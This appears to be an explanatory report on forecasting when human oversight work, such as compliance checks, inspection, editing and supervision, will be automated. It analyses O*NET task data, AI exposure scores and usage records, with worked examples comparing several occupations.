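# Forecasting when the work of overseeing AI will itself be automated

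## Oversight as a set of tasks

Human oversight of AI means that people judge, check or supervise what an AI system produces, and can correct or stop it. For example, a loan officer reviews a model's recommendation, or an editor reads a machine translation before it goes to print. Much of this work resembles work that AI systems already do, which raises the question of when AI will take over the checking. If this happens late, experienced human checkers will be available while AI spreads through the rest of the economy, but if it happens early, there may be fewer human checks while AI systems still make errors that a person would have caught.

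A forecast of when overseeing AI will be automated has to start from individual tasks rather than an occupation, because hardly anyone has the job of "overseer". Auditors, inspectors, editors and team leaders all do some overseeing alongside other work.

### A compliance officer's work, task by task

Compliance officers make sure that people and organisations meet legal and regulatory requirements. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 436,400 of them in 2025, roughly a third in government, and projects 4 percent growth in their number by 2035. O*NET's *Compliance Officers*, a profile in the US Department of Labor's occupational database, breaks the work into 16 tasks, only some of which are oversight. Officers evaluate applications and records for eligibility, visit premises to verify that licences are valid and on display, and verify that a firm has documented its policies and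 put them into practice. They also score tests and rate applicants' ability. Their other tasks include collecting fees, writing letters, preparing reports and keeping up with changes in their industry. An AI system could therefore take over a fair part of the job, such as writing every letter and collecting every fee, without doing any oversight.

Economists call this the task-based view of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the literature on predicting automation, follows the economist David Autor in defining a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". The approach is appealing because jobs usually last longer than the tasks that make them up. Technology has changed what secretaries and software engineers do, yet both occupations still exist.

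Oversight tasks consist of judging quality, checking compliance or supervising others. Judging quality means deciding whether something is good enough, as an examiner does when rating a learner driver. Checking compliance means comparing something with an existing standard, such as a law, a licence condition or a written procedure. Supervising means directing other people's work and monitoring how well they do it. None of the officer's 16 tasks is supervising staff, which is part of the managers' work. For O*NET's *Compliance Managers*, evaluating information for compliance with standards has an importance rating of 94 out of 100, judging the qualities of things or people 78, and guiding and directing subordinates 63.

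### What O*NET records

Most research on AI and work relies on O*NET. The database's lowest level consists of task statements, short descriptions such as "Collect fees for licenses." O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 of them in the current release, 31.0, and each belongs to exactly one occupation. O*NET's *Task Ratings* gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale (50 on the 0-to-100 scale). All other tasks are "supplemental".

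A task's importance and relevance ratings can differ. For compliance managers, developing risk management strategies has an importance of 76, one point above conducting internal reviews and audits, but it is only a supplemental task. Under O*NET's criteria, its relevance must therefore be below 67 percent. A forecaster who weighted tasks by importance alone would give developing these strategies about as much weight as the audits.

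Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, so comparing checks across jobs requires a more general category. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* links the statements to detailed work activities (DWAs), such as "Verify accuracy of records", which many occupations share. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 DWAs and places each under one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity under one broad work activity. One broad activity, "Evaluating Information to Determine Compliance with Standards", appears in occupations that have little else in common.

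O*NET's data have gaps, including for some oversight jobs. The compliance officer profile is only partly complete and shows no importance ratings. Its sample job titles are mostly licensing jobs (driver examiner, licensing analyst, motor vehicle clerk), whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes compliance officers as people who write policies, audit firms and investigate violations. A forecaster who scored this profile alone would mostly be scoring licensing work. More specialised profiles can help. The one for *Environmental Compliance Inspectors* has importance ratings, including 93 for determining the nature of a violation and issuing the notice.

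Another weakness is that some of the task data are old. My Next Move's *Data sources for Compliance Managers* dates the occupation's task statements in O*NET release 30.3 to 2019, before chatbots came into general use. Release 31.0 added or updated task ratings for 205 occupations, fewer than a quarter of those with such ratings.

### What exposure measures

Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do a task or speed it up. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper led by a team at OpenAI. Human raters and a language model judged whether access to a language-model tool would at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality, and the researchers added up the answers for each occupation (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Exposure Scores*). By this measure, 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have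 at least half exposed.

If the task of evaluating licence applications is exposed, a tool could halve the time it takes an officer. The officer might still read every file and decide every case, only faster, or the agency might keep half as many officers, or none. The score is consistent with all of these outcomes because it does not account for what the tool costs, whether the agency wants it or whether the law allows it. Epoch AI makes the same criticism of most of the methods it reviewed. They rate whether AI could do a task in principle, and many do not distinguish fully automating a task from making a worker faster or reducing the skill the task requires. Only expert surveys give dates.

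Exposure is also a poor proxy for job loss, although economists habitually treat it as one, as Autor and Thompson (2026) remark in *Expertise*. In their example, machines take over a quarter of an occupation's tasks. If those are the tasks that need expertise, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises while wages stagnate or fall. If they are the simple tasks, wages rise and employment stagnates or falls. The effect on compliance officers' wages and employment therefore depends largely on whether AI takes over handling fees and letters or reaching verdicts.

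The scores may be least reliable for this kind of work. Lund and colleagues cite a replication in which Yin and co-authors gave the original rubric to three newer models. Average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6 between the models, with the widest gaps for supervisory roles and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. Lund and colleagues favour the explanation that such jobs depend on judgement and relationships that a list of separate tasks leaves out.

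### How tasks depend on one another

Scoring tasks one at a time also leaves out task interdependence, the degree to which doing one task, or doing it differently, affects others. The usual typology of interdependence goes back to the organisation theorist James Thompson (1967), and researchers now apply it to teams that include AI. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), for example, uses a version of it to sort 53 papers.

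With pooled interdependence, people contribute separately and the results add up. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives the example of a call centre, where each worker takes calls without waiting for the others. With sequential interdependence, one task has to come before another. In *Clarifying the muddy concept of home healthcare coordination* (2023), Möckli, Espinosa and colleagues give the example of a patient who needs a prescription before obtaining the medicine. With reciprocal interdependence, tasks depend on each other. Möckli and colleagues describe pain treatment at home, where the patient reports whether the drug works, the nurse monitors its effect, the physician adjusts the dose, and the cycle starts again. Hughes and Habli add an "intensive" type, in which the whole team works together.

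A check is nearly always sequential, because the work must exist before anyone can check it. It becomes reciprocal when the checker sends work back for correction. Either way, a change in one task affects the other. If AI makes licence applications easier to write and twice as many arrive, the reviewing officer has twice the work, even though the task of reviewing has not changed.

O*NET offers little help with this, because its task file records each task's wording, type, number of responding job holders and date, but not its place in a sequence. For example, it shows that compliance officers score tests and issue licences, but not that they score the tests first. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, when they studied how the sequence of work affects automation. They took the order partly from business processes that practitioners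 had documented and partly from a language model that they asked to put O*NET tasks in order.

### Three events that "automated" can mean

People use "automated" for at least three different events, and a forecast will be hard to test unless the forecaster specifies which one it predicts. The table shows what each event would mean for the review of licence applications.

| Event | What happens in the licensing office | What would show it |
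|---|---|---|
| AI is able to do the check | A system's verdicts are as reliable as an officer's | Accuracy tests; exposure scores give a rough hint |
| AI usually does the check | The system assesses most applications, and an officer confirms its verdicts or reads a sample | Observed use, meaning records of how often people use AI for the task |
| No person checks at all | Licences go out although nobody has looked at the application or the verdict | Records of who reviewed and approved each case |

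The events need not happen in this order. An agency may leave a capable system unused for years because of cost, law or habit. Human checking can also end before AI can replace it. An office with too many files and too few officers can begin approving whatever the system drafts, so that neither a person nor a machine is doing the check.

The research literature does not use the word "automated" consistently either. Demirer and colleagues call a step "automated" only if AI completes it without direct human intervention, and "augmented" if a person verifies the result. An AI review that an officer confirms is therefore augmented in their terms, though many people would call it automated. The AI's verdict is also an output that somebody could check, so when AI starts doing most of the reviews, the officer may switch to checking those reviews.

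### Two rival answers

One answer is that AI will take over oversight last. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), an economic study, separates execution, which produces a first version of an output, from evaluation, which decides whether that output is correct and fit for use, and scores O*NET's task statements on this distinction. Gan argues that "an AI-capable task may still require a human verdict", because someone has to certify the result, carry the liability and take responsibility for the judgement. Gan therefore assumes an "oversight residual", a share of evaluation work that stays human however capable AI becomes. Suppose that share is half, and that AI cuts the human labour needed for execution by 10 percent. A role with 60 percent execution tasks then loses 7.5 percent of its total labour, while a role with 40 percent loses 5.7 percent, so roles with more evaluation shrink less.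 Easier execution may also make judgement scarcer, because drafts multiply at once while the supply of people able to assess them is fixed in the short run. Gan did not measure the residual, and allows that licensing and liability rules could make it larger in some occupations than in others.

The other answer is that oversight will be automated early, because much of it consists of reading documents and comparing them with rules. The 2023 exposure scores, as Autor and Thompson reproduce them, were high for occupations that produce text or process routine information, and reviewing a licence application against published requirements is similar work. Gan also warns against equating evaluation with non-routine work. Human checks are also expensive to keep. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a data scientist has AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report. Verifying the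 report takes the same effort whether AI did only the drafting or the earlier steps as well, so the firm saves money by having AI do all the steps in sequence and checking once at the end, though this makes an error along the way more likely. If AI is reliable enough, the firm may even give it a step that a person would do better in isolation, because keeping the person there would interrupt the sequence and add another check. By this reasoning, the checks between steps are among the first that firms will drop, although in the model a person still verifies the final output.

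## Finding the oversight tasks in occupational data

O*NET has two kinds of data that show how much of an occupation is oversight. Its ratings of broad work activities describe the occupation as a whole and take minutes to look up. The task statements take longer because someone has to read and classify each one, but a task-based forecast needs them.

### Reading the work-activity ratings

Five work activities in O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* come close to oversight: evaluating compliance with standards, judging qualities, monitoring processes or surroundings for problems, inspecting equipment or materials for defects, and guiding subordinates, which includes setting performance standards. O*NET classes the first two as information and data processing.

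The table compares O*NET's importance ratings, out of 100, for environmental compliance inspectors and office supervisors. The supervisors' ratings come from *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers*, a Virginia VIEW careers page that republishes O*NET data.

| Work activity | Environmental compliance inspectors | Office supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating compliance with standards | 91 | 73.75 |
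| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 68 | 68.75 |
| Inspecting equipment or materials | 66 | 49.5 |
| Guiding subordinates | 45 | 68.25 |
| Judging qualities | 44 | 67.25 |
| Simple average | 62.8 | 65.5 |

On the simple average, office supervisors rank slightly above inspectors. Adding coaching and consultation, as Gan does when combining O*NET's evaluation activities into one measure, widens the gap to 66.2 for supervisors against 59.4 for inspectors. But the two occupations do different kinds of oversight, which an average doesn't show. Inspectors mostly check compliance, while supervisors do a moderate amount of each kind. AI may become good at checking compliance long before it can manage staff, so a forecaster should keep the five ratings separate.

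The ratings also don't measure amounts of work. A 91 for evaluating compliance doesn't mean inspectors spend 91 percent of their time on it, and the rating doesn't show which of their tasks involve it. The ratings are most useful for shortlisting occupations whose task statements are worth reading.

### Scoring each task statement

Gan had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 score all 19,265 task statements in a 2021 release of O*NET. The rubric scores the dominant act in each task as written, from 0 for pure evaluation, such as reviewing, diagnosing or approving, to 100 for pure execution, such as operating, drafting or calculating. A score of 50 is an even mix. In the rubric's examples, entering patient data scores 95, inspecting each weld against a specification scores 12, and deciding which grant proposals to fund scores 5. Gan hid the occupation titles so the model could not label a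 task as evaluation merely because an auditor does it. A separate run scored how well AI could do each task.

An occupation's execution share is the weighted average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double. Suppose an occupation has two core tasks that score 90 and 10, and a supplemental task that scores 20. The average is (2 × 90 + 2 × 10 + 20) ÷ 5 = 44, so the execution share is 0.44. The mean share is 0.68 across all occupations and 0.62 across white-collar occupations, so a little over a third of white-collar task content is evaluation.

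The scores are stable. Gan rebuilt them on the May 2026 release and got a correlation of 0.996 with the original occupation shares (1 is a perfect match). Hiding the titles worked less well than intended, because the model read 25 statements at a time in O*NET's order, and neighbouring statements often belonged to the same occupation. When Gan rescored 500 statements in random order, the scores moved by 5.8 points on average, but occupation shares shifted by only about 0.01.

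Evaluation in Gan's sense is broader than oversight because it includes diagnosing, prioritising and choosing. For example, an environmental inspector who decides where to take water samples is making a choice, but is not yet judging anyone's work or checking it against a standard. After filtering for tasks with low execution scores, the forecaster still has to decide which of them are oversight tasks.

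The two methods agree only in part. Among 335 white-collar occupations, the execution share has a correlation of −0.35 with the combined O*NET ratings. The correlation is negative, as expected, since more execution should mean less evaluation, but it is weak. Gan doesn't present the score as better than the ratings, which track past employment growth more closely. The score's advantage is that it covers individual tasks, so a forecaster can compare it with a measure of what AI can do.

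### Disagreement between human coders

To test the score, Gan drew 200 statements at random and asked four coders to score them without seeing the occupation titles, the model's scores or one another's answers. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the coders' average. The average correlation between two coders was much lower, at 0.52, and their scores for the same statement differed by 24 points on average. Gan also compared the model with each coder in turn at predicting the average score of the other three. The model did better every time, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.81 against 0.54 to 0.67 for the coders.

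The 0.81 is about as good as could be expected, because the four people disagree so much that their average is noisy. Gan calculates that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.89 against that average. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a panel of people, though neither gives a precise answer.

Some of the coders' disagreement over individual statements has no consistent direction, so much of it should cancel out when averaged over an occupation's roughly two dozen tasks. Gan infers this rather than measuring it, because only 16 of the 180 occupations in the sample contributed more than one statement.

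Differences between coders' average scores do not cancel out. One coder gave the 200 statements an average score of 74.3 and another gave them 55.5. If the scores are read as shares of work, evaluation makes up 26 percent for the first coder and 45 percent for the second. This gap carries over into any forecast that multiplies the evaluation share by another number. If AI took over half of all evaluation, that would be 13 percent of total work by the first coder's scores and 22 percent by the second's, even though both figures make the same assumption about AI.

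Forecasts about single tasks are even less reliable. In Gan's audit, scores up to 35 count as evaluation, scores of 65 or more as execution, and scores in between as mixed. On average, two coders put a statement in the same category only 58 percent of the time. A prediction that a particular check will disappear by a certain year may therefore fail because people disagree about whether the task was a check.

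Running a second language model will not reveal this uncertainty. In a separate test on 500 statements, the scores from two other models had a correlation of 0.99, far higher than any correlation between human coders. It would be safer to run the forecast with both the high and the low human estimates and publish the range. Rankings of occupations are more reliable than the shares, because a coder who scores everything high leaves the order mostly unchanged.

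### Routine evaluators and non-routine executors

Evaluation can be routine, so it will not necessarily be the last part of a job to be automated. A task is routine if it is repetitive and follows rules, whereas its execution score depends on whether the worker contributes an output or a verdict. For example, screening loan applications against fixed criteria is routine evaluation, while performing an unusual surgery is non-routine execution.

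The same is true of whole occupations in Gan's data. Proofreaders have an execution share of 0.48, well below the white-collar average, yet their work is 1.58 standard deviations more routine than average. Mathematicians have a share of 0.73, but their work is 1.69 standard deviations less routine than average. Gan also lists insurance underwriters among the routine evaluators. Their share of 0.30 makes them evaluators, but their routineness is slightly below average (−0.13), so they are routine only compared with other occupations that do so little execution.

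Across white-collar occupations, routineness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in execution share. If AI automates routine work first, then some checks, such as proofreading, should be automated early, and some production, such as writing mathematical proofs, should be automated late. AI's recent results in mathematics are a reason to doubt that proof writing will be automated late, and therefore to doubt that routineness is a useful guide to what will be automated first.

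### Classifying real task statements

The table classifies eight statements from three occupations. Those for compliance officers come from O*NET, those for product inspectors from Virginia VIEW's *Inspectors, Testers, Sorters, Samplers, and Weighers*, and those for office supervisors from Transfer Virginia's *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers*, which also reproduces O*NET data. The classes are based on Gan's rubric and the definition of an oversight task, and are not Gan's own scores.

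| Occupation | Task statement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | "Identify compliance issues that require follow-up or investigation" | Oversight | Checks compliance |
| Compliance officer | "Administer oral, written, road, or flight tests to license applicants" | Execution | Produces the evidence; scoring the test is a separate task |
| Compliance officer | "Issue licenses to individuals meeting standards" | Ambiguous | Could mean deciding who qualifies, or only the paperwork |
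| Product inspector | "Measure dimensions of products to verify conformance to specifications" | Mixed | Measuring is execution, comparing with the specification is a check |
| Product inspector | "Discard or reject products, materials, or equipment not meeting specifications" | Ambiguous | Rejecting is a verdict, discarding may only carry one out |
| Product inspector | "Mark items with details, such as grade or acceptance-rejection status" | Execution | Records a verdict that someone has already reached |
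| Office supervisor | "Evaluate employees' job performance and conformance to regulations" | Oversight | Judges quality and checks compliance |
| Office supervisor | "Prepare and issue work schedules, deadlines, and duty assignments" | Ambiguous | Directs other people's work, but the act itself is drafting a schedule |

The ambiguous cases matter because the two readings lead to different forecasts. Handing the issuing of licences to AI removes a human check if the task includes deciding who qualifies, but automates only the paperwork if an officer has already decided. Compliance officers have a separate task of evaluating applications, which suggests that issuing is only paperwork, but in a small office the same person may well do both at once.

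Searching for words such as "observe" or "monitor" won't reliably identify oversight tasks. Environmental inspectors have a task that begins "Learn and observe proper safety precautions", where "observe" means "follow". Office supervisors "Participate in the work of subordinates", which sounds like supervision but describes the supervisor doing the work.

Other statements combine several acts. One of the two highest-rated tasks for environmental inspectors covers determining the nature of a violation, deciding what to do about it, issuing the written notice and taking part in hearings. AI could draft the notice while an inspector still decides whether there was a violation. The forecaster should split such a statement and score each part, ideally after asking someone who does the job. Where the wording leaves real doubt, it is best to calculate the result both ways.

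The difference is large for environmental inspectors. Eight of their 26 task statements plainly describe checks, including examining permits and verifying that firms handle hazardous chemicals properly. These make up 32 percent of the total weight when core tasks count double. Five more tasks prepare for a check or gather evidence for one: choosing which sites to investigate, interviewing people about suspected violations, recording field conditions, taking samples, and testing samples in a laboratory. Including these raises the share to 54 percent.

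### Weighting tasks by time

Giving core tasks double weight is a crude substitute for knowing how long each task takes. For environmental inspectors, it gives inspecting waste treatment facilities half the weight of learning safety rules. Importance ratings don't measure time either. Determining violations and keeping inspection records are rated equally important, but there is no reason to think they take equally long.

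None of O*NET's task ratings measures duration, so frequency is the best starting point. O*NET's *Task Categories* divides frequency into seven steps, including "More than monthly", "More than weekly", "Daily" and "Several times daily". The forecaster converts each step into a rough number of times a year, for example 250 for a task done every working day, and averages over the job holders' answers. Multiplying this average by the hours each occasion takes gives the task's hours per year, and dividing by the hours for all tasks gives its weight. The durations have to come from other sources, such as time sheets, the logs of case-management software or interviews.

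Suppose that a licensing officer has three tasks:

| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the day's applications | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| Visit premises to check licences | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Write a letter | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 |

The first two tasks are oversight and take 700 of the 950 hours, or 74 percent. Weighting by frequency alone would put oversight at 23 percent, because the officer writes so many short letters. For a mixed task, the forecaster should count only part of the hours, so a task with an execution score of 60 that takes 100 hours a year would contribute 40 hours of evaluation.

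Gan tried weighting tasks equally, by importance, and by frequency, and the resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ones. So the choice between these weights hardly affects which white-collar occupations score high on evaluation. But none of the alternatives includes duration, and the licensing example shows how much duration can change the share within a single job. A forecast of how many hours of human checking will remain needs to include task durations.

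### The proxy problem

O*NET's data describe people overseeing other people, products and firms, so even with perfect weights, a forecaster would have to use them as a proxy for overseeing AI. In the questionnaire behind the work-activity ratings, *Appendix G OE Work Activities Questionnaire Sept 2021* (2021), the examples of judging qualities involve a damaged tree that may need removing, property lost in a fire and a newly discovered ancient artwork.

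A few O*NET task statements come closer. Compliance managers monitor "compliance systems to ensure their effectiveness" and oversee internal reporting systems, such as compliance hotlines. Another task is to audit systems and programs under development to determine whether they "will work as planned". All of these could cover an AI system, but none mentions one. Auditing a system before launch is also a different job from reviewing its output every day afterwards.

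The proxy is better for some tasks than others. Office supervisors review records to verify details, a skill that is also useful for checking records prepared by AI. But they also recruit staff, discuss performance problems with them and talk to union representatives about grievances, tasks with no close equivalent in overseeing software. If managing people turns out to be hard to automate, a forecast based on supervisors' whole jobs will put the automation of AI oversight too late. A forecast based on product inspectors could put it too early, because inspectors usually have a written specification to measure against, whereas someone reviewing an AI-written legal memo may have to work out what a good memo would contain.

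O*NET could close part of this gap, since it already adds tasks as work changes. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, release 29.3 added drone-related tasks for 55 occupations, which AI and human experts identified together. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports emerging tasks for another 49 occupations in the August 2026 release. It also describes plans to expand the description of working conditions from 57 elements to 81. The new elements it names include remote work and electronic performance monitoring, but not reviewing the output of AI.

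Useful new statements would name what the person checks, the standard they check it against and what they can do about an error. For example:

- Compare AI-drafted documents with source records and correct errors before release.
- Approve, change or reject an AI system's recommendation in an individual case.
- Check a sample of an AI system's completed decisions and estimate its error rate.
- Decide which actions an AI agent may take without human approval.
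- Suspend an AI system that breaks its operating limits, and report the incident.

Most of these tasks would belong in existing occupations, since a licensing officer who reviews AI verdicts is still a licensing officer. Some people may do little besides oversee AI, and for them O*NET would need job titles such as "AI output reviewer", "AI agent supervisor" or "AI system auditor". The ratings should also record how long each review takes.

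Gan's rubric works on any list of tasks, so forecasters don't have to wait for the next release. They could apply it to job advertisements for people who review AI output, or to task lists they collect from organisations where such reviewers already work.

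## Scoring how far AI can do oversight tasks

Once forecasters have a list of oversight tasks, they can score how far AI could do each one. Researchers do this in four main ways. Three are judgments about whether AI would make the task much faster, whether it could do the whole task, and whether the task has traits that should make it easy for AI. The fourth is a count of how often people already use AI for the task. The four methods can give different answers for the same task.

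### Saving half the time

The 2023 scores from *GPTs are GPTs* measure time saved. Raters put a task in class E1 if a language model alone would at least halve the time needed to do it at equal quality. They chose E2 if doing so would require extra software built on the model, E3 if it would require the ability to process images, and E0 if AI could not halve the time. An E1 task scores 1, an E2 or E3 task scores 0.5, and an E0 task scores 0.

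These scores describe what GPT-4 could do in early 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) kept the classes but redefined them for current systems. The new definitions assume an AI agent that browses the web and works in office software through the employee's own logins, but has no sensors and no custom link to the employer's databases. Seven language models split each O*NET task into subtasks and gave the task the class that fits its most time-consuming subtask. Their earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), argued that exposure scores are measurements tied to a date and need repeating as AI improves.

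Several of the new rubric's examples are oversight tasks. Physical inspections that require touch or special instruments are E0, as are sign-offs that regulations require someone to give in person. Checking prescriptions against drug-safety databases and regulations is E2, because it depends on a reliable link to those databases.

Because a task's class depends on its most time-consuming part, a high score for an oversight task is weak evidence of who will make the final decision. Suppose a reviewer spends four hours reading a file and five minutes deciding whether to approve it. If AI can halve the total time by doing most of the reading, the task is E1, even if only the reviewer may make the decision.

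### Doing the whole task

Gan had a language model apply a more demanding criterion, rating whether AI as of 2026, with the usual tools, could perform a task to a professional standard. The rating covers only technical feasibility, not whether using AI would be legal or worth the cost. On this measure, the average AI-capable share is 0.36 across all occupations and 0.49 across white-collar ones.

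*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) rates how much of a task AI can do on four levels instead of using a single share. At level 0, AI has no meaningful role. At level 1, it helps step by step while a person does the task. At level 2, an AI agent completes large parts, but a person must do an essential step or review the result. At level 3, the agent does everything, and the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. Two language models rated 18,796 O*NET tasks for the agents available in October 2026. A person who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers agreed closely with them (κ = 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

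After weighting tasks by employment in 146 countries, the researchers put 35.2 percent of the world's task time at level 2 or 3, but only 2.5 percent at level 3. They also recorded what keeps a task from reaching level 3: physical barriers, accountability (the law or liability rules require a person to do or sign the work), trust between people, or access to systems and places. Recording the barrier is useful because different changes could remove each one. For example, a new law could immediately remove the need for a signature, but better robots would not.

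The definition of level 2 causes a problem for oversight tasks because it includes human review. If writing a report is at level 2, someone may still have to check the report. If checking the report is also at level 2, that person might redo half the check or only read the AI's verdict before confirming it. A forecaster has to separate these cases to estimate how much human checking will remain.

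### Traits that should make a task easy

Scores that describe current AI soon go out of date. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to avoid this by scoring four traits that do not depend on any particular model:

- how much people differ in their ability to do the task, on the theory that evolution has had less time to perfect skills that vary widely, such as mathematics
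- how much training data exists for it
- how much tacit knowledge it takes, meaning knowledge that people find hard to put into words
- whether the human brain has a built-in advantage at it, as it does in handling objects

Three language models scored each of the four traits from 0 to 2, and Schaal averaged the traits with equal weights. Management was among the most exposed types of work, along with science and engineering, while maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least exposed.

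The result for management deserves some caution. Schaal expects tacit knowledge to protect experienced workers, but with equal weights it makes up only a quarter of the score, so the other three traits can easily outweigh it. Schaal had no human raters check the scores, and one of the three models returned usable ratings for only about 60 percent of tasks. The scores also have no natural unit, so a higher score means that a task should be easier to automate, but the scores don't measure how much time AI would save or when.

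### What people already use AI for

Massenkoff and McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, combined the 2023 scores with records of use in *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026). A task counts only if Claude's records contain at least 100 work-related uses of it and its 2023 score is at least 0.5. It then receives a weight between 0.5 and 1:

weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated uses ÷ all uses)

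A use counts as automated if the person hands the task over with little further input, or if a company's software calls Claude directly. Suppose the records for a task contain 300 chats, 120 of them automated, and 100 direct calls from software. Then 220 of the 400 uses, or 55%, are automated, and the task's weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

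Recorded use is far below what the 2023 scores suggest is possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude covered only 33 percent. They give authorising drug refills, a task close to oversight, as an example of one with no recorded use. The 2023 raters judged it fully exposed to AI, but someone with the authority to prescribe normally has to do it.

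The measure misses AI from other companies, including specialised compliance software. It also excludes any task that was judged to score 0 in 2023, however often people now use Claude for it.

Anthropic's May 2026 data on individual tasks give more detail. Editors are a useful case because their work includes several kinds of oversight. The table's second column shows the share of uses that were automated, and the third shows the share in which people asked Claude to check or comment on work they brought.

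| Editor's task | Automated | Checking the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| Verify facts, dates and statistics | 34% | 34% |
| Proofread for errors | 29% | 28% |
| Evaluate and edit manuscripts | 10% | 29% |
| Recommend accepting or revising a manuscript | 38% | 14% |
| Approve proofs before publication | No data | No data |
| Supervise reporters and other editors | No data | No data |

People already use AI to check text and even to recommend whether to publish it, but approving and supervising do not appear in the data. This may only be because there was too little use to report. Data are also missing for some tasks that don't involve managing people, such as monitoring changes in records law, a desk-based compliance task for document management specialists. These specialists also classify documents, and when people use Claude for that task, 89 percent of the uses are automated.

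### Five oversight jobs compared

The next table uses three of the rubrics to rate one typical check from each of five occupations. The ratings are examples based on the published definitions, not scores from the researchers' datasets, which average over all of an occupation's tasks.

| Job and check | Time saved (2026 classes) | Whole task (level and barrier) | Schaal's traits |
|---|---|---|---|
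| Compliance officer: compare a licence application with the published requirements | E1, or E2 if the officer's login does not give access to the records | Level 2, accountability | Favour AI: written rules, plenty of text |
| Financial examiner: confirm a bank's assets from its accounts and loan files | E2 | Level 2, accountability and access | Mostly favour AI, but spotting a doubtful loan takes tacit knowledge |
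| Auditor: reconcile a ledger with bank statements | E1 or E2, depending on access | Level 3 once the agent has access | Favour AI |
| Product inspector: measure parts against a specification | E0 | Level 0, physical | Favour people: handling objects |
| Office supervisor: evaluate an employee's performance | E0 if it is mostly observation and conversation, E1 if it is mostly reading records | Level 1, trust | Mixed: much tacit knowledge, but people vary widely in ability |

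For desk-based checks, the main uncertainty is whether AI has access to the systems it needs. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño use the auditor's reconciliation as an example of a task that AI could barely speed up when it could only chat, but that an agent with access to both systems can now finish alone. Newer ratings also score this kind of work higher relative to other jobs. Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 scores with a version of their own index adjusted to match Claude use. Average exposure fell in 20 of 22 occupational groups, but rose from 0.52 to 0.55 in business and financial operations, the group that includes compliance officers, financial examiners and auditors.

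Physical inspection scores low under all three rubrics, partly because the first two assume AI without sensors or a body. A low score for AI exposure does not mean that people will keep doing the product inspector's check, because a factory could automate the measurements with cameras and gauges. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) included robots and ordinary rule-based software in its ratings of tasks in 124 countries. It found that machines doing physical work account for about a quarter of the automatable tasks in rich countries and about 5 percent in poor ones.

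Their ratings also give reason not to use American scores everywhere. Occupation rankings have a median correlation with the US ranking of 0.95 in high-income countries but 0.76 in low-income countries. Automation is more feasible where firms keep digital records. A licensing office that works on paper, for example, would first have to digitise its files.

Estimates differ most for managing people. Schaal ranks management near the top, but usage data suggest a lower rank. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of Claude sessions. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of context. Many also named building trust and managing people, especially those with at least 15 years' experience. These are the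 opinions of people who already use AI a lot and may underestimate how fast it will improve, but they help to explain the gap. A manager's job includes dealing with staff as well as preparing budgets, plans and reports, which AI can draft, and an average score for the whole job hides the difference between these tasks.

Averages can also hide differences by seniority. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scored job advertisements and found that exposure varies between senior and junior jobs in the same occupation. A single score for auditors covers both the trainee who reconciles ledgers and the partner who signs the audit opinion.

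The measures agree closely overall, but much of that agreement can come from separating desk work from physical work. The 2023 scores have a correlation of 0.93 with those from *The Delegation Divide* across occupations, 0.80 with Gan's across white-collar occupations, and 0.72 with Schaal's. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 between its own measure and the 2023 scores, but only 0.38 to 0.43 among tasks without a physical barrier. The measures are reliable for comparing a compliance officer with a product inspector, but much less reliable for comparing a compliance officer with an auditor.

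Mouchel and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested how well scores identify the tasks people use Claude for. Among tasks that the 2023 raters considered feasible, the old scores reached 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The new ratings reached 0.64 to 0.67, which still leaves many mistakes.

### How one choice can reverse a ranking

The 2023 scores give half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. Changing this weight can reverse the order of two occupations. Suppose 10 percent of a financial examiner's work is E1 and 60 percent is E2, because most of it depends on banks' internal systems. Suppose 30 percent of an editor's work is E1 and 10 percent is E2. The exposure score is the E1 share plus the weight times the E2 share:

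| Weight on E2 | Financial examiner | Editor | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Editor |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Financial examiner |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Financial examiner |

The order changes at a weight of 0.4, although nothing about AI or either job has changed.

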